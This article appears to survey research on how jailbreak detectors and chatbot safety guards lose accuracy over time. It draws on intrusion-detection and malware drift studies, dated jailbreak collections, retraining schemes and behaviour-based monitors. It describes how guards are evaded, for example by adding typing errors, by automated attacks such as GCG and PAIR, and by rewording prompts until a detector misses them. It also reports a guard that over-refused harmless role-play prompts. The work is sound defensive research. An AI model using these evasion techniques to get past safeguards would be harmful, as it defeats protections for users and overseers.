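One result from 1998 seems to contradict this. An anomaly detector trained only on normal behaviour caught every user-to-root attack on one of the target machines, with slightly more than 10 false alarms a day. But it examined the sequences of requests that particular system programs made to the operating system, not network traffic. A single program normally makes a narrow range of requests, so an attack stands out. Chatbot prompts range from tax law to vampire fiction, so they are probably closer to general network traffic, where unusual activity is not a reliable sign of harm.

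### Is there a single rate of decay?

The DARPA tests compared old attacks with new ones but covered only a few months, so they don't measure how fast a detector gets worse. Results from longer malware measurements vary. The classifiers that Herzog and colleagues tested lost the equivalent of 10 to 19 points of F1 a year on recent Android apps, but some didn't decline at all on older collections.

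Even a single classifier tested on a single collection doesn't decline at a steady rate. In the four-year version of TESSERACT, Drebin's score fell until the third year and then levelled off. Extrapolating from the first two years, a developer would have expected a score near zero by the fifth year. Measuring only the last two would have led them to conclude that training data doesn't go stale.

The rate also depends on what the detector measures. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared several sets of input properties on UGR16, a collection of network traffic. One set contained ordinary traffic statistics. Another described the pattern of connections between machines, such as how they form groups. A third contained only properties that scored as stable. The score combines how much a property changes from one period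 to the next with how far it has moved from its starting point, so a property that drifts slowly in one direction doesn't count as stable.

In one scenario, a measure of retained performance in the last test period was 0.38 with the ordinary statistics, 0.52 with the connection patterns and 0.60 with the stable properties. The researchers attribute this to limits on what attackers can change. An attacker scanning a network can alter packet size and timing but must still contact many machines. A jailbreak is similarly constrained because it must still obtain a harmful answer, although a guard has to recognise that purpose from text.

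These studies don't support a single rate of decay for security data, or even a typical one, so they provide no basis for quoting a half-life for jailbreak data.

### Slightly altered attacks and entirely new families

Since new attacks are scarce, researchers often make artificial ones by altering attacks they already have. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested whether these are a fair substitute for zero-day attacks, which it defines as attacks from families the detector has never encountered. Zaro originally planned to use altered attacks as the main test of novelty and to check them against a few families removed from training. The altered attacks failed this check so badly that the check became the focus of the study.

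Zaro used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of network traffic recorded over five days. Each record, called a flow, summarises one exchange between two machines in 82 numbers, such as its duration and the sizes of its packets. Zaro removed addresses, ports and timestamps, which would have let a detector recognise the attacking machine instead of the attack. Zaro also removed duplicates and a few records with conflicting labels, leaving about 1.7 million flows. The attacks fell into six families, including denial of service, port scans and password guessing.

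Zaro trained four models to separate attacks from harmless traffic. Two, a random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees. The other two are neural networks, a small convolutional network (1D-CNN) and a small transformer (FT-Transformer). Zaro set each threshold so that the model flagged 1% of harmless flows in a separate validation set, and ran the whole experiment with five random seeds, which changed the sampled flows and the models' starting points.

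For the held-out-family test, Zaro removed one attack family, trained the models on the other five, and measured how many attacks from the missing family the models caught. Zaro repeated this for each family.

Zaro altered the known attacks by changing only the 42 properties that an attacker could influence, such as the timing and size of the packets sent, and left the victim's replies unchanged. Zaro used several search methods to look for the changes most likely to fool each model. The largest change counted in the main result roughly doubled or halved a typical property. Zaro also created artificial novelty in a second way, by blending flows from two different attack families.

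| Share of attacks detected | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known families, unaltered | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Known families, altered (worst result) | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Blends of two known families | 94.8% | 93.4% | 90.8% | 70.6% |
| Families absent from training (average) | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

All four models detected at least nine in ten altered attacks, but three of them missed most attacks from families absent from their training data. Results on altered attacks also don't show which model to choose, because the random forest and XGBoost did equally well on those, but the random forest detected almost twice as many attacks from the absent families.

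An exact search on a sample of flows showed that at least 99.8% of the sampled attacks could not have escaped the tree models through any permitted change of the size Zaro used. The neural networks' high detection rates apply only to small alterations. When Zaro allowed changes of about a factor of five, the convolutional network's detection rate dropped to 18.7% and the transformer's to 66.7%, while both tree models stayed above 99%.

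#### Differences between families and between seeds

The averages conceal very large differences between families.

| Family absent from training | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
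| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attack | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |

Every model caught distributed denial of service attacks, in which many machines flood one target, even though the training data left them out. Zaro suggests that these attacks resemble ordinary denial of service, which was still in the training data. But when ordinary denial of service was removed and the distributed kind left in, both neural networks missed about 96% of the ordinary attacks. A developer therefore can't assume that a guard trained on one of two related jailbreak techniques will catch the other.

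Changing only the random seed could determine whether a model caught an attack family. The transformer caught 88.2% of botnet attacks with one seed and none with the other four. The random forest caught between 80.8% and 85.1% of port scans with two seeds and between 22.9% and 25.9% with the other three. A researcher who trained a model only once could therefore have reported either success or failure. The botnet and web-attack rows are especially uncertain because each test contained only 221 botnet flows and 32 web-attack flows.

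Anomaly detectors, which are designed to notice anything unusual, did not solve the problem. Zaro trained two of them on harmless traffic alone, and at the same 1% false positive rate they caught 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks on average. This fits Sommer and Paxson's argument, because harmless traffic includes many odd flows and the detector flags an attack only if it looks stranger than 99% of harmless traffic. Zaro also tried tree models that learned each attack family separately and flagged traffic when they weren't confident that it was harmless. This raised XGBoost's average from 40.2% to 52.7% but lowered the random forest's from 76.2% to 67.0%.

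#### Good rankings with poor detection

Many papers on detectors report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It summarises performance over all thresholds, including those that would flag half of all harmless inputs.

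On attack families absent from training, XGBoost and the random forest had similar average AUROCs (0.966 and 0.963), but at a 1% false positive rate XGBoost caught 40.2% of the attacks and the random forest caught 76.2%. For port scans, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 but a detection rate of 9.7%.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every attack at a low false positive rate. If it scores every attack above 95% of harmless inputs and below the other 5%, its AUROC is 0.95. But at a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless inputs, it catches nothing, because every attack scores below that threshold. A chatbot guard often has to work at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less, where the gap between AUROC and the detection rate can be even larger.

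#### A second dataset, and the limits of both

Zaro repeated the experiment on the corrected version of another dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three seeds and without the transformer. The models again caught nearly all known attacks and at least 96.3% of slightly altered ones. On average, the random forest caught 83.3% of attacks from families absent from training, XGBoost 71.0% and the convolutional network 28.5%. Every model still did worse on these families than on known attacks. The gap was smaller than in the first experiment for both tree models, and shrank by more than half for XGBoost.

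The results for individual families changed even more. XGBoost caught 4% of password-guessing attacks in the first collection and 100% in the second, without training on that family either time. How well a detector catches attacks from an unfamiliar family seems to depend at least as much on the particular recordings as on the family.

Zaro altered the attacks by changing the numbers that describe a flow, not the packets themselves, and most of the altered flows were arithmetically inconsistent. For example, the bytes per second might no longer equal the total bytes divided by the duration. When Zaro reran the main attacks with these relations enforced, the gaps remained between 24 and 70 points. But nobody knows whether an attacker could produce real traffic that matches every altered flow. The neural networks were also small, and larger ones might do better.

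The main limit for studying ageing is that five days of traffic contain almost no long-term drift. Zaro also trained the models on the earliest 70% of each family and tested them on the latest 30%. Detection of known attacks hardly changed for the tree models and fell to 96.2% for the convolutional network. The false positive rate rose from 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. Removing a family hurt performance far more than this small step forward in time, but the experiment cannot show how often new families appear.

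That frequency is what links the study to the multi-year measurements. Let $n_t$ be the share of attacks at time $t$ that come from families absent from the training data, and let $D_{known}$ and $D_{new}$ be the detection rates for the two kinds of attack. The overall detection rate is

$$D_t = (1-n_t)\,D_{known} + n_t\,D_{new}.$$

Based on XGBoost's figures from the first collection, the same model would detect 88% of attacks if a fifth came from new families, and 52% if four-fifths did. A detector can therefore decline slowly for years and then lose a third of its detections in a month if attackers adopt a technique its developer never collected examples of.

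### Five predictions for jailbreaks

None of these studies involved a language model. The following predictions are inferences from network and malware data, and they could be wrong if text classifiers generalise better than detectors that use packet sizes or app permissions.

1. Random splits will overstate how well a guard performs on future jailbreaks. Popular exploits have many near-copies, just as malware does, so a dated split should give a lower detection rate at the same false positive rate.

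2. A guard will lose accuracy gradually while attackers reword known exploits, and abruptly when they adopt a new family. There should be exceptions in both directions. The DARPA systems missed some trivial variants, and they caught new attacks that left familiar traces.

3. A guard's resistance to variants will not show that it resists new families. Paraphrasing or translating known jailbreaks tests whether the guard recognises them in another form. To estimate its performance on a new family, a developer has to remove whole families from training, and should do so with several families and several seeds.

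4. Frequent retraining will recover much of the gradual loss, even with few new labels, as labelling 1% of new apps each month did for malware classifiers. It will do much less against a new family until somebody has noticed the first successful attacks and labelled them.

5. Measures averaged over all thresholds, such as AUROC, will hide failures at a usable false positive rate. A guard could have an AUROC above 0.95 on a new jailbreak family and still miss most of its prompts at the threshold where the developer actually runs it.

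## Ten months of dated jailbreaks and the decay of a fixed detector

Testing these predictions requires dated jailbreaks, which most public collections lack. Piet and colleagues assembled JailbreaksOverTime, a collection of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from late February to late December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the next nine, much as Pendlebury and colleagues had done with Android apps.

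### Where the prompts and dates came from

A chatbot provider's own traffic would be the best source, but providers keep it private, so the researchers combined three public sources. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted exploits and voted on whether they worked. The researchers took the vote counts from 188 copies of the site saved by the Internet Archive. They dropped exploits that needed several turns or had no blank for a payload, which left 76 exploits.

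Votes don't show how often people used an exploit, so the researchers simulated its use. They estimated each exploit's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) for every day by interpolating between the saved copies. They then assumed two kinds of attacker. Novices pick an exploit with a probability proportional to its net votes, while experienced attackers follow trends and pick in proportion to how fast its votes are rising. For each day the researchers drew ten jailbreaks, and each had an even chance of coming from either kind of attacker. With $v_i$ for the net votes of exploit $i$ and $v_i'$ for their rate of change, the probability of drawing it is

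$$p_i = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\max(v_i,0)}{\sum_j \max(v_j,0)} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\max(v_i',0)}{\sum_j \max(v_j',0)}.$$

Suppose there are only two exploits. The older one has 300 votes and has stopped gaining, while the newer one has 100 votes and gains 10 a day. Novices choose the older exploit three times out of four, and experienced attackers never do. Each group supplies half of the day's jailbreaks, so the older exploit accounts for 37.5% of them. An exploit enters the simulation only on the day of its largest vote count, which the researchers treat as the day it became widely known.

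Another 900 or so jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a dated collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites. Its labels were a poor fit for training a detector, so the researchers searched the 2,674 distinct prompts marked as jailbreaks for reusable exploits. They excluded 1,036 by keyword, mostly long role-play stories written to obtain explicit content, and checked the remaining 1,638 by hand, including 318 that contained phrases typical of reusable exploits. They kept 938 and later removed a few whose dates were inconsistent.

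Most of these exploits had no payload, so the researchers gave each one a different harmful request from existing lists. This prevents a detector from scoring well by memorising a few common requests.

The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a public chatbot. Some of its users had tried jailbreaks, so the researchers ran every prompt through the language model Mistral, flagged toxic answers with OpenAI's moderation tool, and read the 1,200 prompts that produced them. They found 54 jailbreaks. Jailbreaks that failed against Mistral could still be in the harmless set. The set can also include plainly worded harmful requests, because "harmless" here means only "not a jailbreak".

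### A detector trained on the first month

The detector is a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which the researchers fine-tuned to label prompts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. If the jailbreaks were spread evenly over the period, the detector would have missed about one a month at the start and 21 a month at the end.

Over the whole test period, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks, plus or minus 2.0 points across ten training runs. In the last month it caught 94.5%, but this figure comes from a single run, and the 1.3-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The detector's confidence scores are better evidence of a steady decline. The researchers took the lowest score any jailbreak received each day, and the 28-day average of these scores fell slowly over the period.

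This decline is much milder than in the Android tests, where Drebin's detection rate averaged 48% over two years. One likely reason is the shorter period. Another is that a language model has already learned from a huge amount of text that differently worded instructions can mean the same thing, while Drebin learns only from its list of app properties.

Small declines matter for a guard that handles millions of prompts, but the measurement is coarse. A false positive rate of 0.1% is about 20 of the 19,650 harmless prompts, so a few unusual ones can move the threshold. Setting the threshold to give exactly 0.1% also requires labels for the test data.

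The researchers also tested PromptGuard, a ready-made guard from Meta. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 86.9% of the jailbreaks, while the detector trained on one month of this collection caught 98.0%. PromptGuard is also a far smaller model, so its training data may not be the only reason it caught fewer.

### Retraining with human labels and with the detector's own

The researchers then retrained the detector every week on all the data collected so far. In one version, every new prompt had a correct human label. In the other, called self-labelling, the previous week's detector labelled the new prompts, and the next detector learned from those labels as if they were correct. Self-labelling needed human labels only for the first month, or around 2,400 prompts if the data were spread evenly.

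Both versions caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They varied by less than 0.1 points between training runs, compared with 2 points for the fixed detector. Self-labelling worked because attackers changed their exploits slowly. The current detector usually still recognised a slightly different exploit when it appeared. That new example helped the next detector recognise exploits that differed a little more.

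Self-labelling failed under less favourable conditions, while human labels kept working in every setting the researchers tried.

| Initial data and retraining | False positive rate | No retraining | Human labels | Self-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week, weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| One week, monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 95.6% |
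| One week, every two months | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| One month, weekly, most uncertain half only | 1% | 98.0% | not tested | 97.8% |
| One month, weekly, most uncertain tenth only | 1% | 98.0% | not tested | 96.8% |

With one week of initial data, the self-labelled detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it lost its advantage over the fixed detector as the retraining interval grew. At 1%, it caught fewer jailbreaks than the fixed detector even with weekly retraining (97.5% against 98.0%). The retraining interval mattered less with a full month of initial data, when monthly self-labelling still caught 99.7% of jailbreaks in the final month.

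In the malware tests, labelling a few uncertain apps each month recovered much of the loss. The last two rows differ from that result because people supplied the malware labels. A detector's own labels are most likely to be wrong on the examples where its confidence is lowest, so a training set of only those examples has a high share of errors. A developer who can pay for a few human labels should get them for uncertain prompts, and one who relies on self-labelling needs to keep the easy prompts as well.

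The choice of model mattered too. The researchers also tested TinyLlama, which is about a third of the original model's size, and a version of the original with only its final classification layer trained. With human labels, both caught at least 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. With self-labelling, TinyLlama's detection rate rose only from 93.5% to 94.6%, and the partly trained model's fell from 96.4% to 95.6%. Detectors that take less compute to train may therefore need more human labelling, which offsets some of the saving.

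Retraining on all past data also takes more compute as the collection grows. This was manageable for ten months, but Piet and colleagues expect it to become a problem over several years.

### Two attack families the detector had never met

JailbreaksOverTime contains only exploits that people wrote by hand. To see the effect of a real change of technique, the researchers generated attacks with two automated methods, GCG and AutoDAN. GCG searches for a string of characters, often meaningless to people, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. AutoDAN also searches for attacks but produces more natural text. The researchers paired each of 24 GCG exploits and 32 AutoDAN exploits with 50 harmful requests.

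| | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts tested | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Share that obtained a harmful answer | 74% | 77% |
| Share of those caught by the updated detector | 14% | 10% |
| Share of those caught by the behaviour-based monitor | 79% | 51% |

The updated detector caught 99.7% of handwritten jailbreaks but missed at least 86% of the successful automated ones. This matches the abrupt failure on new families expected from the network data.

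The detector caught about a tenth of all prompts from these two families, including unsuccessful attempts. If attacks like these made up 6% of all jailbreaks, they would lower the overall detection rate by about 5 percentage points, as much as nine months of gradual change lowered the fixed detector's rate. If they made up half, the overall rate would fall to about 55%.

Self-labelling would probably make this worse. Each missed jailbreak enters the next training set labelled "harmless", so the next detector learns to let similar prompts through. Although self-labelling helps a detector keep up with gradual change, it would reinforce the detector's mistakes about a new family of jailbreaks.

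The detector missed most of these prompts, even though all of them contained an openly harmful request. This may be partly because the researchers didn't label a harmful request as a jailbreak unless it included an exploit, so training favored the wording of 2023's exploits over harmful content as a warning sign.

### Monitoring what a prompt does

The behaviour-based monitor in the table tests whether a suspected exploit makes a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse, rather than learning what jailbreaks look like.

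1. The monitor considers only prompts whose answers OpenAI's moderation tool flags as harmful. This removes most ordinary traffic cheaply.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, separates the suspected exploit from its payload and replaces the payload with a blank. It did this correctly in 95% of cases in a separate test.
3. The monitor fills the blank with ten different harmful requests, each from a different category of harm, and sends the results to Mistral.
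4. The moderation tool checks the ten answers. If they cover at least five categories of harm, the monitor labels the original prompt a jailbreak.

Counting categories instead of harmful answers prevents the common mistake of treating a prompt that produces only one kind of harmful answer as a reusable exploit. If the original prompt is a long story about violence, for example, the model may ignore the inserted request and continue the story. All ten answers would then be harmful, but the prompt would score one out of ten because they would all be about violence.

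The monitor caught 95.9% of the handwritten jailbreaks that obtained a harmful answer, at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught only 81.5% of all handwritten attempts, because it ignores those that fail. Its performance stayed constant over the ten months, and it needed no labelled training data. On the automated attacks, most of its misses came from the second step, because GPT-4o-mini had trouble separating the exploit from the payload when part of the prompt was nonsense.

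The monitor's main drawback is that it works only after the model has produced a harmful answer. It can alert a developer to a new exploit, but the first users may already have what they wanted. Each suspicious prompt also requires one model call for splitting, ten for testing and ten moderation checks.

The monitor also raises false alarms, some on harmful requests that the lightly safeguarded Mistral answers even without a jailbreak, and others on harmless texts with words such as "wound" or "abuse". Piet and colleagues doubt that it is accurate enough to label training data automatically, and suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts.

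They calculated that having the monitor check everything the updated detector let through would raise the detection rate from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. On a service with 1,000 jailbreaks among a million prompts, that means about one more jailbreak caught for every 1,000 extra false alarms. That is a very bad trade while attackers stick to familiar exploits. The monitor is mainly useful against new families of jailbreaks. If all 1,000 jailbreaks used GCG, the detector would catch about 120 of them and the monitor about 590.

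Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, tried to detect new jailbreak families without waiting for harmful answers. They removed one of eleven attack methods at a time and checked whether their system could detect a stream of attack prompts switching to the missing method. They cite JailbreaksOverTime but did not rerun its test.

Their system uses the protected model's internal representation of each prompt to compute a conformal p-value for every known attack method, just as Transcend compares a new app with earlier ones. It raises an alarm only if recent prompts fit none of the known methods, so a switch from one known method to another should not set it off. A version that considers only recent prompts detected 46% of the switches to an unseen method, while one that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in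 1,835 streams that stayed with one known method.

The system had the most trouble noticing unseen methods that were close to a known one, with a correlation of 0.98 between a method's distance from the nearest known method and its chance of detection. This may not be a serious problem, since a guard is more likely to catch an attack that resembles its training data. The larger limitation is that the test streams contained only attacks and used one method for 500 prompts before switching. Real attacks are mixed together and hidden among harmless prompts, and the system did worse when known and unseen methods alternated.

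### How far the 2023 numbers reach

Piet and colleagues limited their study to reusable, handwritten exploits that work in a single turn, and assumed that attackers neither know about the detector nor adjust to it. They expect that attacks spread over several turns, or written for a single request, could change at a different speed. The role-play stories they excluded from JailbreakHub were written for a single request, and they outnumbered the exploits the study kept. An attacker who adapted to the detector would presumably do much better, by rewording a prompt until the detector missed it.

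The simulation may also understate drift, judging by how the researchers drew the samples, though they didn't measure this. They drew about 3,000 jailbreaks from 74 exploits (two of the 76 never came up), so each exploit appears about 40 times on average, usually with a new payload. Half of each day's sample is based on total votes, which an exploit can keep long after people lose interest in it. Many jailbreaks in the December test data could therefore use exploits that were already in the first month's training data.

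If, hypothetically, 60% of the last month's jailbreaks used exploits from the first month and the detector caught all of them, an overall miss rate of 5.5% would mean that it missed about 14% of the others. A test that reported old and new exploits separately, as the DARPA evaluations did, would show how often the detector misses new ones.

Adding each exploit to the data only on its peak day may instead overstate the detector's decline. The first month excludes exploits that people had already posted but that became popular later, and a real developer could have collected those that month.

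The second inference is that detection may have been too easy, because nearly all the jailbreaks came from websites where people share exploits, while all the harmless prompts came from one chatbot. The researchers also added a short connecting phrase before the payload in many JailbreakHub prompts to match the style of JailbreakChat. A detector could score well partly by distinguishing shared templates from ordinary chat. The 54 jailbreaks found in WildChat would make a fairer but small test.

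The false positive rate may not carry over to another service either. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for five jailbreak detectors on four language models so that each would flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations exceeded 5%. On ToxicChat, another collection of real users' prompts, one detector flagged 2.3 to 5.4 times as many harmless prompts as intended. Thresholds set on one real-user collection worked better on the other, though not perfectly. This supports Piet and colleagues' decision to use real conversations, but a developer would still have to reset the threshold on their own traffic.

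### Evidence since 2023

Nobody seems to have repeated the ten-month test on newer prompts, and the large collections published since then aren't suited to it. JailbreakDB, which Hong and colleagues (2025) released with *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, has 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources but no date column. Each prompt's source could give a rough idea of its age, but not of when people used it. *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) collected prompts from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and elsewhere between April and August 2025, then expanded them to 10,000 by varying them and generating synthetic ones. The synthetic prompts have no meaningful date, and five months is short for measuring decay. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updates one guard on ten attack types in sequence, but the sequence isn't based on dates, so the results don't measure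 how often new types appear.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examines change over time in WildChat's dated conversations. The toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed about the same from month to month. The chatbot's answers became less toxic in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to an update of the underlying model.

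This fits slow drift among ordinary users but is weak evidence for it. The researchers counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's message and the answer scored above a toxicity threshold, whatever technique the user tried. They measured complexity with properties such as length, vocabulary and compressibility, but two exploits can be similar in all of these and still share no feature that a guard could recognise.

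Meanwhile, researchers kept publishing new attacks. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers published between 2023 and early 2026, and merged them into 2,521 distinct groups. The share of reported attacks that were new peaked at 26.9% in the second half of 2023 and then settled at around 18%. Both figures are uncertain because papers often rename old attacks. For example, GCG appears under 29 names.

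The number of new attacks in research papers peaked during the period that JailbreaksOverTime covers, yet the handwritten exploits in that collection changed slowly. That number is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a guard's training data goes stale. Staleness depends on how many attackers adopt the new attacks, which a catalogue of papers doesn't record.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent dated evidence. It describes a commercial guard that the Chinese company Sangfor deployed on March 30, 2026. Between April and June, Sangfor identified 15 kinds of threat that the guard handled badly enough to need new training. The researchers, some of whom work for Sangfor, released test sets for six of them, covering three jailbreak techniques and three harmful topics that were missing from the training data.

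| Threat | Type | F1 of the March guard |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Technique | 84% |
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | Technique | 73% |
| Mathematical symbols | Technique | 58% |
| Misinformation about physical harm | Topic | 61% |
| Help with gambling | Topic | 52% |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | Topic | 22% |

The same guard scored between 77% and 94% on six public safety benchmarks, so those gave little warning of its worst failures.

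F1 also doesn't distinguish missed attacks from false alarms. On gambling, the guard caught 43% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones. On role-play, it caught 97% of harmful prompts but also flagged 67% of harmless ones, apparently because it had learned to treat role-play itself as an attack. Old training data can therefore lead to over-refusal as well as missed attacks. A study like JailbreaksOverTime would not show the over-refusal separately, because it fixes the false positive rate over the whole test period.

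Sangfor chose these threats because they had got past the guard, so the scores don't estimate its average decline. Not all of the threats were new, either. Role-play was already a common jailbreak technique in 2023, and another company's guard, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 93% on the classical Chinese prompts without training on Sangfor's data. Some of the 15 threats may therefore have exposed gaps in the original training data that a developer could have filled before releasing the guard.

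## How model updates and attackers' choices change which jailbreaks are collected

Sangfor's test sets contain threats that got past its March guard, and most jailbreak collections come about in a similar way. People record an attack because it worked on some model at the time. Once the developer trains on that attack, it stops working, and attackers switch to others that still work or look for new ones. Those attacks make up the next collection, so its contents depend on what the developer trained on.

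This selection makes progress hard to measure. Suppose a developer collects 100 jailbreaks that all work on its current model. Their success rate starts at 100%, so on any other model it can only stay the same or fall, even if that model is no safer. The collection leaves out attacks that fail on the current model but would work on the other one.

A jailbreak collection can depend heavily on one target model. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced JailbreakHub, which supplied some of the prompts in the ten-month dataset. On one of JailbreakHub's sources, a website where people state which model a prompt is for, 90% of the jailbreaks targeted GPT-3.5 and fewer than 3% targeted GPT-4. The average length of new jailbreaks peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT. People may have written longer prompts to get around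 new safeguards, though longer prompts were not significantly more successful.

### Adversarial drift

Chatbot users also change their prompts for reasons unrelated to safeguards, such as a new programming language becoming popular. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) distinguishes this ordinary drift from adversarial drift. In adversarial drift, only the attacks change, and the change depends on the classifier in use and is meant to make it fail.

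One attack on classifiers has two phases. The attacker first submits test inputs and notes which ones the classifier accepts as harmless, then blends and slightly alters those inputs to produce many more attacks. The attacker needs only the access any customer has, not knowledge of how the classifier works. People do much the same thing when they try jailbreaks on a chatbot and post the successful ones for others to modify.

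The same attackers would therefore produce different collections against two different guards, so a developer that trains on another company's jailbreaks may prepare for attacks that its own users have no reason to try. By the same reasoning, a developer has some influence over which attacks come next. Sethi and Kantardzic warn that an attacker who learns too much about the training data can imitate harmless inputs perfectly, which makes retraining on the same properties useless. They prefer a classifier that is slightly easier to evade if the defender can still notice the attacks and recover.

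They also found that common drift detectors, which rely on a few labels, missed adversarial drift. The researchers' own method detected it with labels for under 6% of the data on average, but they tested it on simulated attacks.

By this definition, the ten-month dataset contains adversarial drift only with respect to ChatGPT, because the researchers trained their detector later and the attackers had never encountered it.

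### Early tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Shen and colleagues ran old jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. They had grouped their prompts by similar wording into 131 "communities", and chose five prompts from each of the 11 largest. They combined these 55 prompts with 390 questions that OpenAI's policy barred the model from answering, and asked each question five times. They also tested 129 prompts from smaller communities.

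| GPT-3.5 version | Success rate without a jailbreak | Major communities, average | Major communities, best prompt | Smaller communities, average | Smaller communities, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.867 |

The June update made almost no difference. By the November version, about 71% of the prompts from the major communities had a success rate below 0.1. The model was less likely to answer a question with one of these prompts added than the same question on its own. The November model also refused simple arithmetic questions that came with one of the old jailbreaks, so it was probably reacting to the familiar wording rather than to any harm in the question.

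That made the protection easy to get around. Adding typing errors to 5% of a prompt's words raised the average success rate from 0.103 to 0.388. With errors in 10% of the words, the best prompt's success rate rose from 0.477 to 0.857. An attacker usually needed fewer than ten tries to beat a prompt's original success rate. Three prompts from smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged, perhaps because they were too rare for OpenAI to notice.

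Chu, Liu and colleagues repeated a set of attacks every two weeks in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), later published as *JailbreakRadar*. On February 16, 2024, OpenAI switched its standard GPT-3.5 service from the June 2023 version to one from January 2024. Most handwritten jailbreaks then stopped working, as did most that disguise a request by encoding or translating it. On GPT-4, which stayed on the same version, the researchers found only small declines in two attacks.

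Three automated methods remained fairly effective on GPT-3.5 after the switch. GPTFuzz makes random changes to handwritten templates and keeps the ones that work. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a prompt after each refusal, and TAP extends this to a branching search over many candidate prompts. All three can replace wording that a model has learned to refuse, so a method can still be effective after all the prompts it previously produced have stopped working.

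### Do updates make old attacks fail?

In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen models with the same three jailbreak methods and found that updates did not consistently make the models more resistant. Of the GPT-3.5 versions, the November 2023 one resisted jailbreaks best, and the January 2024 one was weaker. The latest GPT-4o they tested was the most resistant GPT-4o version. Llama 3's small chat model did better than Llama 2's against PAIR and TAP but worse against GPTFuzz. The newest Qwen model improved at 7 billion parameters but not at 32 billion.

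These reversals may happen because safety training can make a model worse at other tasks. The November version of GPT-3.5 scored 0.189 on a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative, while the versions before and after it scored above 0.7. When Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model on about 20,000 safety examples, it became more resistant to jailbreaks but got worse at three of the ordinary classification tasks. A developer who wants that performance back may loosen the safeguards, perhaps without checking whether old jailbreaks work again.

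*JailMeter* (2026) found a more favourable trend. It tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, and success generally fell on newer models. However, some small models resisted attacks only because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions, which a more capable successor may be able to follow. Chu and colleagues had seen this with requests translated into Zulu, which succeeded more than three-quarters of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but at most 21% of the time on the other six models. An attack that fails today can therefore succeed when models improve, but a developer who collects only successful attacks will not have it.

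Studies that judge an attack's success in different ways are hard to compare. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that attacks in languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when a program checked the answers for certain keywords, but 2.7% of the time when a language model scored how well the answers served the harmful request. If one study finds that an old attack still works and another finds that it doesn't, the difference may be due to how they judged success rather than to the models they tested.

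#### Jailbreaks that stop working by chance

An update can also break a jailbreak by accident. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using small models. A language model first learns from a huge amount of general text, a stage called pretraining, and then gets further training that includes refusals. The researchers pretrained three models on each of 25 collections of text. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training in different random orders, then tested all 150 resulting models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

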